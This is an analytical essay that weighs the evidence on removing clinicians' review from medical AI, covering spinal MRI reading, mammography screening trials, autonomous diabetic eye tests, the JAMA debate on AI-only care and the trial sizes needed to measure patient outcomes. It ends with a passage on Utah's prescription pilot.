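In *When can we Kick (Some) Humans "Out of the Loop"?*, Muyskens, Savulescu and colleagues argue for removing the specialist's review from a real service where patients are waiting. Their case is Spine AI, a program that one of them helped to develop at Singapore's National University Hospital. It reads MRI scans for lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spaces that nerves pass through in the lower spine. At present the software marks and grades the narrowing, a radiologist corrects the marks, and the software then writes the report. In a trial run, its grades were about as good as those of radiologists who specialise in the condition.

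Singapore performs about 67,000 of these scans a year. Muyskens and colleagues estimate that the software cuts reporting time from about 10 minutes a scan to 3. That would save about 7,800 hours a year, worth up to 780,000 Singapore dollars in radiologists' pay.

The saving is probably smaller. In the experiment behind the estimate, Lim and colleagues timed radiologists on the scans of 25 patients (*Improved Productivity Using Deep Learning-assisted Reporting for Lumbar Spine MRI*, 2022). The radiologists averaged 124 to 274 seconds a scan without the software and 47 to 71 seconds with it, so none can have saved more than 227 seconds on average. At that rate Singapore would save about 4,200 hours. Inexperienced readers may save more time. Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence significantly reduces lumbar spine MRI interpretation times* describes a test at another Singapore hospital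 in which novices' average time fell from about 23 minutes to 9.

A bigger problem for the argument is that these savings come with the radiologist still checking every scan. If reading time falls from 10 minutes to 3, removing her would save only the remaining 3 minutes per scan, or about 3,350 hours a year. Singapore can get 70% of the possible time savings while still requiring a human decision, and radiologists who need 3 minutes instead of 10 can handle more than three times as many scans.

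The case for removing the radiologist is stronger where nobody can spare even those 3 minutes, because the alternative to a machine's reading is no reading. Muyskens and colleagues point out that in poorer countries patients can wait months for a diagnosis, and some scans are never read.

They divide the patient's care into seven steps, from the first visit to the treatment recommendation, and propose to automate only the radiologist's part in the middle. They would allow this when

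- the software is at least as good as a human expert at the task;
- an error would do the patient little harm;
- the gain in wellbeing from faster, cheaper or more accurate readings is large.

They also want the task to be one that isn't importantly human, and measuring a spinal canal seems a safe example.

They answer several objections. The program highlights the region on which it bases each grade, so a clinician can check its reasoning to some extent. Its developers trained it on Chinese, Malay, Indian and white patients, which lowers the risk of bias for those groups, though others would need further tests. Patients seldom meet their radiologist, so they would lose little human contact. They answer the complaint that this is hardly automation if a surgeon still decides on treatment by saying that they never meant to remove everyone, and that a hospital would still need fewer radiologists.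 They predict, but do not argue, that public distrust will fade once people understand how low the risks are.

The claim that an error does little harm is weakest where it relies on a surgeon to examine the patient, look at the scan and decide whether to operate. A surgeon is a good safeguard against false alarms but is less help to patients the software wrongly clears, because they may never be referred to her. Surgeons are also often scarce in the countries where scans go unread, as Muyskens and colleagues acknowledge. Their second condition is therefore easiest to meet in Singapore, which has radiologists, and hardest to meet in the places that have the most to gain.

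One of their own examples does not fit well with the same condition, that the harm from an error be low. They mention a Hong Kong trial of software that looked for bleeding in the brain with no human check, and a missed bleed can kill. The condition makes more sense as a comparison between the harm from the machine's errors and the harm from leaving the scan unread. It would then allow more automation in a hospital with no radiologist than in one with ten.

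### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Researchers have tested reduced human review on a large scale in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, and researchers have tried relaxing this standard by different amounts.

In AITIC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Spain compared two ways of reading mammography exams from the same 31,301 women. In the standard method, two radiologists read each exam independently. In the other, software cleared the exams it rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second method cut the radiologists' reading by 63.6%. It raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share recalled for further tests from 4.8% to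 5.5%.

That is about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls. There were roughly seven extra recalls for each additional cancer, close to the 7.6 recalls per cancer under standard reading. The extra cancers and recalls came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin image slices, detection and recall rates stayed stable while the amount of reading still fell by 65.5%.

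Comparing the strategies on the same women avoids the common problem of one group being healthier than the other to begin with. However, radiologists also read every exam in the standard way, so the saving is only a count of readings that the new strategy would not have needed.

The bigger gap concerns interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and a programme that clears exams too freely will have more of them. If the software cleared a woman's exam but the two radiologists found her cancer, she would be treated, and nobody could observe the interval cancer she might have had under the software alone. AITIC can count women like her, but it can't compare interval cancer rates under the two strategies.

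Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues calling for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme adopts the strategy. Until now radiologists have done some of this while reading the images, because they notice when one is badly positioned.

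Earlier simulations were more optimistic about recalls. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes one, run on past exams, in which software cleared normal mammograms and recalled suspicious ones by itself. It predicted 62.6% less reading, close to the reduction measured in AITIC, and 25.1% fewer false positives, whereas recalls rose in AITIC. Because the two designs differ, AITIC's result doesn't directly refute the simulation, but it is a reason to distrust recall forecasts made from old images.

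*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI. The software sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist still read every exam, but the AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

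A programme that goes from two readers to a minimum of one can cut its reading by at most half, so MASAI's 44% reduction was already near the limit. If other work stays the same, that reduction lets the same radiologists screen about 1.8 times as many women, and AITIC's 63.6% would let them screen about 2.7 times as many. The difference is a fair estimate of how much screening volume a programme loses by requiring at least one human reader.

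MASAI has the evidence on interval cancers that AITIC lacks. Over two years, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had an interval cancer, against 1.76 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% more. The trial therefore shows that the AI strategy is not much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better. Gommers says the results don't support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every exam. It isn't yet known whether AITIC's strategy can achieve its saving without many more interval cancers, and a randomised trial of that strategy with two years of follow-up would be the natural next step.

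### Finding more cancer is not always a benefit

Some cancers would never have troubled the patient. Finding them is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary surgery and worry. A strategy that detects more cancers may just be detecting more of these.

MASAI's totals give some support to the worry about overdiagnosis. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, but only 11 fewer cancers then appeared between screenings in the AI group (82 against 93). That leaves 65 additional cancers in groups of almost equal size. Some of them would presumably have surfaced after more than two years, and finding those early may help, but others might never have surfaced. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ, meaning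 they had not spread into surrounding tissue. This adds to the worry because in situ cancers are the type most suspected of being overdiagnosed.

Later screening rounds should help show whether the software was finding cancers early or overdiagnosing. If the AI group has fewer cancers next time, the software was finding them early; otherwise, overdiagnosis becomes more likely. This uncertainty also affects MASAI's figure for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, because overdiagnosed cancers count as caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

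The risk of overdiagnosis is a poor argument for having a person review every case, because the extra detections in MASAI occurred even though a radiologist read every exam. A programme concerned about overdiagnosis can raise its threshold for recalling patients, whether a person or an AI reads the images.

### Eye tests for people with diabetes

Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, can cause blindness. Early treatment can usually prevent this, and American guidelines recommend a yearly eye exam, but many patients never get one. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI system, now called LumineticsCore, that diagnoses the disease without a doctor. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the retina, and the software gives a result during the visit. In its main trial it detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those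 without it.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 17,000 patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine, which began installing the AI system in some of its clinics in 2020. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients who had their yearly eye test rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at clinics that adopted the system and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the adopting clinics gained 7.6 percentage points more. Among Black patients, testing rose by 12.2 points at the adopting clinics and fell slightly elsewhere. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and the pandemic disrupted care during this period, so other differences between the clinics may explain part of the gain.

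A rise in testing has to make up for any disease the software misses. If eye doctors never missed a case and every test at the adopting clinics had moved to the software, the clinics would have detected 46.1% of all cases before the change and 47.5% afterwards (87.2% of 54.5%), so the benefit would nearly disappear. The true gain is probably larger, because eye doctors do miss cases, many patients still went to them, and a case the software misses one year may be caught the next. Still, an 8-point rise in testing can make up for only a small loss of accuracy.

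*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger increase in a randomised trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21. One group was assigned to the AI test during a diabetes appointment, and the other was referred to an eye doctor with extra encouragement to go. All 81 patients in the AI group had the test, while 18 of 82 in the other group saw an eye doctor within six months. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system, which has no clearance for patients this young.

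The software flagged 25 of the 81. Based on a retina specialist's review of the images, it had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies about 10 real cases and 15 false alarms. Without the software, all 81 would have been referred. Of the 25 flagged, 16 saw an eye doctor. Eye doctors therefore saw almost the same number of patients from each group, 16 and 18, but perhaps six of the 16 had the disease, compared with none of the 18.

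Part of this gain comes from putting a camera in the clinic, which would help even if a person read the photographs later. A trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, comes closer to isolating the effect of waiting for that person. The software flagged 275 of the 827 patients screened. The researchers told some of the flagged patients at once and the others only after a human had graded their images. In the first group, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second. Even if the human grading was accurate, the delay was enough to lose about 12 patients in every 100.

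American clinics have nonetheless made little use of the technology. AOP's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024) reports on a national database in which only 4.2% of patients with diabetes had eye imaging for retinopathy over five years, and AI screened 2.2% of those. Regulators had already accepted AI acting alone, so a requirement that humans make the decision can't be the whole explanation. Researchers cited by Eyes On Eyecare (2025) blame low payment, the price of cameras and the cost of connecting them to clinic computers.

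Britain went further with a less ambitious design. *Diabetes and artificial intelligence beyond the closed loop* reports that Britain's national programmes have used automatic graders for low-risk eye images for many years, with acceptable safety. Scotland began in 2011. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* argues that blindness will keep falling only if an organised programme that invites patients and follows them up comes first. On that view, the software removes one bottleneck in an existing system.

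### The next queue

Faster screening can move the shortage from the people who read images to the people who treat patients, depending on who was being tested before. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports a primary care programme that referred 27.2% of patients to an eye specialist. At that rate, testing 1,000 patients by machine leads to 272 specialist appointments. At the Johns Hopkins clinics without AI, about 400 of every 1,000 patients had a yearly test, and each test required an eye specialist. A similar clinic could test everyone by machine and send fewer people to specialists than before, though those patients would be sicker and need longer appointments.

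Where almost nobody was being tested before, every referral is new work. The Rwandan software flagged a third of the patients screened, and about half of those it flagged promptly still did not attend their referral. A country that buys the software without hiring anyone to treat retinopathy will mostly get a longer list of people who need treatment. Hospitals can use the list to treat the worst cases first, but fewer people will keep their sight than the number of tests suggests. The same goes for spinal scans without spinal surgeons. Estimates of the benefit lost to delay should therefore be based on patients treated, because the number of scans read will overstate it.

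### Machines for the poor

The remaining objection is that automation may become a second-class service if rich patients see a doctor and poor patients get a machine. At the Johns Hopkins clinics that adopted the system, patients' average household income was $63,400 in 2019, compared with $90,200 at the others. The software also screens only for retinopathy, so it could miss a choroidal melanoma, a cancer at the back of the eye, according to Medical Xpress (2024). A specialist who examined the eye might see it.

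But these patients were often not seeing a specialist. A trip to the eye doctor can cost a day's wages, and the head of one group of Southern California clinics told KFF Health News that his patients "don't eat if they don't work". At Johns Hopkins, testing among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, rose from 30.2% to 43.8% at the clinics with AI and fell elsewhere. The gain was only 2.8 points among patients who did not speak English, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

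As defenders of the human requirement can point out, the choice between a machine and nothing results from a budget, and a government could pay for more eye doctors. A cheap machine may well weaken the pressure to do so. But patients who need a test this year can't wait for a specialist who hasn't started training. In the youth trial, 85% of those who had the AI test said they would be likely to choose it again, and 57% said the same of an exam by an eye-care provider. A clinic that offers the AI test to everyone, and helps the patients the test flags see a specialist, is not giving its poorer patients less than they had.

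## How much proof is needed before AI acts without a doctor

The eye test for diabetes does one narrow job, so a trial could check its answers against those of experts. A program that interviews patients, diagnoses whatever is wrong and prescribes treatment is much harder to test. In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay predicting that such programs would soon do better without a doctor than with one. Much of the debate since then has been over what would count as proof.

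### The case for leaving the doctor out

The essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) has four authors. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow there. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic, and his father Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist.

They start with five mental tasks that doctors do: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing what the guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. They say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at all five, and they expect the gap to widen because the models are improving and doctors who rely on them may lose skill. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors working with AI, so a doctor who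 corrects its answers will probably make care worse. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

The step from "better than doctors" to "better than doctors with AI" relies on the reviews of human-AI pairs described earlier, in which most participants never learned whether they had been right. It also depends on how accurate the AI is. Emanuel's example is an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. By the formula in the section on human checks, a doctor reviewing its answers would improve accuracy only if they were more than 999 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, which hardly anyone could manage. If the AI is right 88% of the time, about what the best system discussed below achieved in simulation, the ratio is a little over 7, and a good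 reviewer might well exceed it.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) takes some of its evidence from very hard cases. In one of the main studies it lists, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists managed 15.9% on 302 of them. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors get far more than one in six ordinary cases right, so these scores are a poor guide to ordinary practice.

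The essay also draws a comparison with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. This comparison gives the 2030 forecast less support than it seems to, because up to twenty years passed between those two events. Doctors also have to find the relevant facts, while chess players can see them all on the board.

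The Khoslas have money at stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, which uses AI in primary care and would gain from looser rules. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in healthcare companies. These financial interests are a good reason to check their studies closely, but they don't make the studies wrong. Doctors who want to keep the requirement also depend on it for income.

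### Curated facts and the doorman

The best-known reply came from Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he had predicted that the best care would come from doctors using AI, and that AI-only care would be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and Baker-Butler, whose answer Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), quote him as accepting that AI will often outperform humans "given a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way.

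Many of these tests use curated cases, in which someone has already interviewed the patient, left out what didn't matter and written down the rest. For a study in *Science*, researchers at Harvard gave OpenAI's o1-preview model notes on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, while two experienced doctors did so 55% and 50% of the time. The model's lead over the better doctor was about nine patients. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that the model didn't interview or examine anyone or decide on any tests, and worked from what the emergency team had gathered.

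An essay on Vinay Prasad's blog about medical evidence describes the "autonomous" AI in these studies as a model plus an unseen person who prepared true facts for it, and whose work nobody counted. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in the clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs. Real records contain many such errors, such as an old misdiagnosis that staff have copied from note to note. But these records mislead doctors too, so judging whether the result counts against AI acting alone requires knowing how often doctors repeat the same planted errors.

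Wachter's other objection concerns the parts of a job that nobody lists. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains what he calls the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. Similarly, a doctor does more than diagnose and prescribe. She may have to break bad news or help a patient decide between two treatments that are equally good on paper.

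Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that doctors, unlike doormen, make many fatal mistakes. They compare keeping the doctor to keeping human drivers when robotaxis have fewer fatal crashes. Their answer works only if AI alone is safer than a doctor with AI, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

Another problem with the analogy is that a doorman can take in parcels without also opening the door. Likewise, a doctor could explain a diagnosis, comfort the patient and talk through the options without the power to overrule the software that made the diagnosis. The doorman argument is therefore a good reason to keep employing doctors, but it supports requiring a human decision only where the unlisted work changes the decision itself. Sometimes it does, as when a doctor notices during small talk that a patient is confused about her tablets and prescribes something simpler.

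Wachter now expects AI to learn to work out what matters in a messy real case. He still disagrees with the essay, mainly about how much of medicine consists of other things and how long patients will value getting them from a person.

### Who tells the machine what is wrong

Wachter cited an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which chatbots diagnosed medical cases much less accurately when lay people consulted them than when researchers entered the written cases directly. Wachter thinks this shows that patients usually don't know which details are important, so a doctor has to draw them out.

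Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness. In their example, the written case described the worst headache of the patient's life, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, but the participant told the chatbot about a "bad headache". A person who had that headache would be unlikely to play it down. This is a fair criticism of the study as a test of how patients describe their own symptoms.

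But second-hand accounts are common in medicine. In the Kenyan trial discussed below, 23% of the patients were under five, so an adult had to explain what was wrong. Relatives also speak for people who have dementia or are too ill to talk. The objection also doesn't address Wachter's main point, which is about details that a patient doesn't think to mention. Whether the software asks about them depends on how well it interviews people.

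The best evidence on that comes from AMIE, a Google chatbot built to take a medical history. Trained actors played patients in 159 simulated consultations, and physicians rated how well AMIE and human doctors questioned the actors. For drawing out the patient's complaints, the raters judged AMIE favourably 97% of the time and the doctors 50%. AMIE was also rated higher for asking about past illnesses (85% against 50%) and current medication (68% against 45%).

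These figures are shares of favourable ratings and don't show what proportion of the important facts AMIE found. The consultations took place by text chat, which suits a chatbot better than a doctor used to seeing and hearing her patients. The patients were also played by actors who knew their parts. AMIE's results weaken the claim that software can't ask good questions, but they don't show how it copes with a frightened or rambling patient.

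A study by Zeltzer and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* did involve real patients, in 461 visits to an online urgent care service. AI questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and decided on treatment. Reviewers later rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'. Emanuel and Baker-Butler treat this as settling the "curated facts" objection. It is the strongest single study on their side because the AI questioned patients directly, without a clinician selecting the facts for it.

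Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out several limits of the study. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, yet the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The researchers did not blind the doctors who judged the recommendations. Busy physicians also may not have read the recommendations available to them, which weakens any claim that they rejected good advice.

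The 21% has both a benefit and a drawback. An AI that passes difficult cases to a doctor is safer than one that guesses, and a service could use it on that basis. But the comparison then covers only the cases the AI answered. A patient whose case it declines still needs a doctor and may have lost time.

### A simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious test of AI working through whole cases. The AI agent, MIRA, operates a copy of a hospital's electronic record system. It questions patients, orders and reads tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, schedules surgery and decides whether to admit them, choosing from more than 85,000 options.

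On 311 cases drawn from the records of real emergency patients, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians who worked under the same conditions scored 78.1%, and a group of mostly junior doctors scored 71.1%. The gap between MIRA and the board-certified physicians is about 30 patients, which is too large to be luck. MIRA also asked for physical examination findings in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the board-certified physicians.

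The "patient" was a second AI that answered questions using the history clinicians had written in the real patient's notes. In Ferber and colleagues' tests, it answered rephrased questions consistently 99.4% of the time and never gave away the diagnosis. Real patients, however, contradict themselves, forget things and change their story when a different person asks. MIRA had to ask for the facts, which is harder than reading a prepared summary, but clinicians had already decided which facts were worth recording.

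All the cases also belonged to one of eight diseases, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. In a larger set of 574 cases, MIRA got 98.6% of the appendicitis cases right but only 72.4% of the pneumonias. The test did not measure whether MIRA could tell patients with these diseases from the many in an emergency department who turn out to have nothing serious. Ferber and colleagues call for prospective studies in real hospitals before anyone concludes that such a system is safe.

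### Better decisions without better health

Even if all these results hold up in practice, patients might be no healthier. Sumant Ranji, a physician, makes this argument in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, drawing on decades of attempts to improve the quality of hospital care. Researchers in that field have repeatedly improved processes (what staff do) without changing outcomes (what happens to patients). Most of the evidence for AI concerns processes, including taking a history, choosing a test, making a diagnosis and following a guideline.

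An invented example shows how a large gain in diagnostic accuracy can produce a much smaller gain in health. Suppose AI raises the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 90%, or 100 more per 1,000 patients. Half of those 100 patients would have had the same treatment anyway, because the wrong diagnosis and the right one call for the same drug, or for none. Of the other 50, 40 take the new treatment. If it prevents a bad outcome in a quarter of them, 10 of the 1,000 patients benefit, a gain of one percentage point.

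A correct answer is more closely tied to better health in some tasks than in others. Finding the right insulin dose lowers blood sugar fairly directly, while correctly naming the virus behind a cold changes almost nothing for the patient.

Ranji's main example is a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work doctors do elsewhere, either had help from GPT-4o or worked as usual. The software read what the officer typed into the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which the officer could ignore.

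Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with AI had 74% higher odds of making an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of choosing an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failures were no less common with AI, occurring in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%), compared with 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). A treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed more urgent care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

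Those raw figures look slightly worse for AI, but the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI.

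The trial could not establish whether the outcome improved, so Ranji's statement that it did not is a little too strong. Agweyu and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller reduction. If the best estimate is right, AI prevented roughly a quarter of the failures at about four cents a patient, which any clinic would want. If it's wrong, the better paperwork may have done nothing for patients.

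The same trial offers some support for letting AI act alone. Experts examined 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed it fully in only 195 cases, and the experts judged the officers' response unjustified in 716. This looks like the behaviour that the *JAMA* essay blames for poor results from human-AI pairs. But no group of patients received the AI's decision without an officer, so the trial doesn't show that patients would have been better off that way.

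### Why outcomes take so many patients

Trials of outcomes need to be large because bad outcomes are usually rare and chance affects the totals. Let *p* be the average rate of the bad outcome in the two groups, *d* the difference the trial is designed to detect, and *n* the number of patients in each group. By chance alone, the measured difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

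By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference must be larger still, by another 0.84, so it has to equal about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² ≈ 16, and a rule of thumb:

patients per group ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For a fall from 10% to 9%, *p* is 0.095 and *d* is 0.01, so each group needs about 13,800 patients. In the invented example, detecting the rise in correct diagnoses from 80% to 90% would take only about 200 patients per group, even though both changes describe the same benefit. Unsurprisingly, researchers have mostly published studies that measure correct diagnoses.

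| Rate of bad outcome without AI | Rate with AI | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 440 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,300 |
| 10% | 9% | about 13,800 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,400 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 11,000 |
| 2% | 1.8% | about 75,000 |

Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. Trials that randomise clinicians need even more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this, which meant that detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5% would have taken about 33,000 patients. They report an estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000.

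Even at the Kenyan clinics' fast pace of about 800 patients a week, enrolling 100,000 would take nearly two and a half years. The Kenyan results came out eleven months after the last patient joined, and by then developers had released stronger models than GPT-4o. Supporters of autonomous AI often say that a disappointing result applies only to an old model. They may be right, but then so does a good safety record. A regulator who accepts a new version without a full trial has to assume that the update preserved whatever made the old one safe.

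Very rare harms are even harder to rule out. If a trial of *n* patients records no case of some harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. To be reasonably sure that a system causes fewer than one death in 10,000 patients, researchers would have to follow 30,000 patients and see no such deaths. Few trials are that large, so this evidence has to come from monitoring the system once it is in use.

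Some tasks are much quicker to test. The *JAMA* essay cites a randomised trial from 2023 in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under ordinary care took more than 56. Blood sugar changes within days and patients measure it often, so a modest trial can detect a large gain. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, a system that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* explains that clinicians set the targets and limits, and that the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to get help. Clinicians have system-level control but no longer approve each dose.

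### Whether doctors meet the same standard

New doctors don't have to be tested in a trial with 13,800 patients in each group before they practise. They pass exams, which measure knowledge, and work for some years under supervision. Figures on how doctors perform in practice are incomplete. In Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says "we don't have a good handle" on how often doctors misdiagnose, and he wants studies to measure this for comparison with AI. He and Baker-Butler cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living at home had prescriptions for drugs that specialists consider inappropriate for their age.

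These numbers are serious, but they don't show that AI would make fewer mistakes. A model that follows the guidelines perfectly might avoid the inappropriate drugs and still make mistakes that doctors rarely make.

Some critics ask for too much proof. In Blaze Media's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), a physician complains that none of Emanuel's evidence comes from randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials in several centres with hard clinical endpoints. Such trials are the standard for drugs, but a patient usually knows whether she is talking to a doctor or a machine, and it's unclear what the placebo would be. Randomisation and hard endpoints are reasonable demands that a trial of AI can meet.

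One good reason to ask more of software than of a new doctor is that the doctor's years of supervision also count as evidence. Senior colleagues watch her treat real patients and give her more independence as she earns it. An AI system that has passed a set of written cases is at the stage of a student who has passed her exams. Holding it to the doctor's standard would mean a long period of supervised work with real patients, followed by permission to act alone, granted in stages. Few systems have had that.

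Cost is the other reason to ask for stronger proof from software than from a doctor. A trial with 27,600 patients is far too expensive to run for one doctor, who may see a few thousand people a year. For software that will advise millions, the cost per patient is tiny, and the result applies to every copy as long as the version and the setting stay the same. Asking for stronger proof is therefore sensible even for someone who doesn't think machines are more dangerous than people.

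How much proof to require also depends, as with the unread spinal scans, on the care patients have now. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. Even there, tests have to compare AI with the care people actually get. The Kenyan patients already had clinical officers working under regular audits, which was a harder standard to beat than no care.

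### A trial that could decide it

The studies so far mostly don't make the comparisons needed to decide between Emanuel and Wachter. Some test AI alone on invented or simulated patients, and the Kenyan trial tested AI with a clinician on real ones. Settling the question would require a trial that randomly assigns real patients to AI acting alone, a doctor working with the same AI, or a doctor without it.

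The trial could enroll adults and children who come to primary care with a new problem. The AI in the first group could order tests and prescribe, and would refer patients to a doctor whenever it was unsure or they needed a physical examination. Researchers would count every patient in their originally assigned group, including those the AI referred, so that it couldn't improve its results by referring hard cases. They would measure deaths, unplanned hospital admissions and unresolved illness over, say, three months, and ask patients about their care. The experts who judge disputed cases would not know which group a patient came from.

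If about 10% of patients have bad outcomes and a difference of one percentage point matters, the trial needs about 41,000 patients, or 62,000 if it randomises clinics or clinicians and the Kenyan multiplier applies. That is large, but the Swedish mammography trial enrolled more than 100,000 women. At the Kenyan pace of enrolment, a trial that began in January 2027 could have published results around the middle of 2029, just in time for the essay's forecast.

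If patients did at least as well with AI alone as with a doctor and AI together, Emanuel and his colleagues would be right about that kind of care. If the doctor's presence led to fewer admissions, the unlisted work Wachter describes would be a likely explanation, and its effect would have been measured without anyone having to list the work. If AI made better diagnoses but patients did no better, that would support Ranji. Some people would not change their minds, because measuring outcomes cannot settle who should answer for a decision. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, as UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports.

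Waiting for the trial delays any benefit to patients. In a health system that treats a million such patients a year, AI would prevent 10,000 bad outcomes annually if it cut the rate from 10% to 9%, but would cause 10,000 more if it raised the rate to 11%. Nobody yet knows which is nearer the truth. A health system can reduce this problem by testing the AI as it introduces it. Since it can't install a new system everywhere at once, it could choose at random which clinics go first and compare them with the clinics still waiting. Few patients would wait longer than they would have anyway.

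Emanuel says trials of AI-only care are rare because nobody has settled who approves it, who pays for it and who is liable when it goes wrong. The people who set the rules want to see the trials first. Some are allowing AI to do simpler tasks anyway. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions by itself, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026).

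## How law, liability and payment keep a clinician in the decision

In Utah only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription, so a company whose software renews one is practising without a licence, however good the software is. Utah left that law in place for its pilot. Instead, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had already signed in October 2025, commits the state's licensing division not to act against Doctronic, the company in the pilot, as long as it follows the agreed safety rules.

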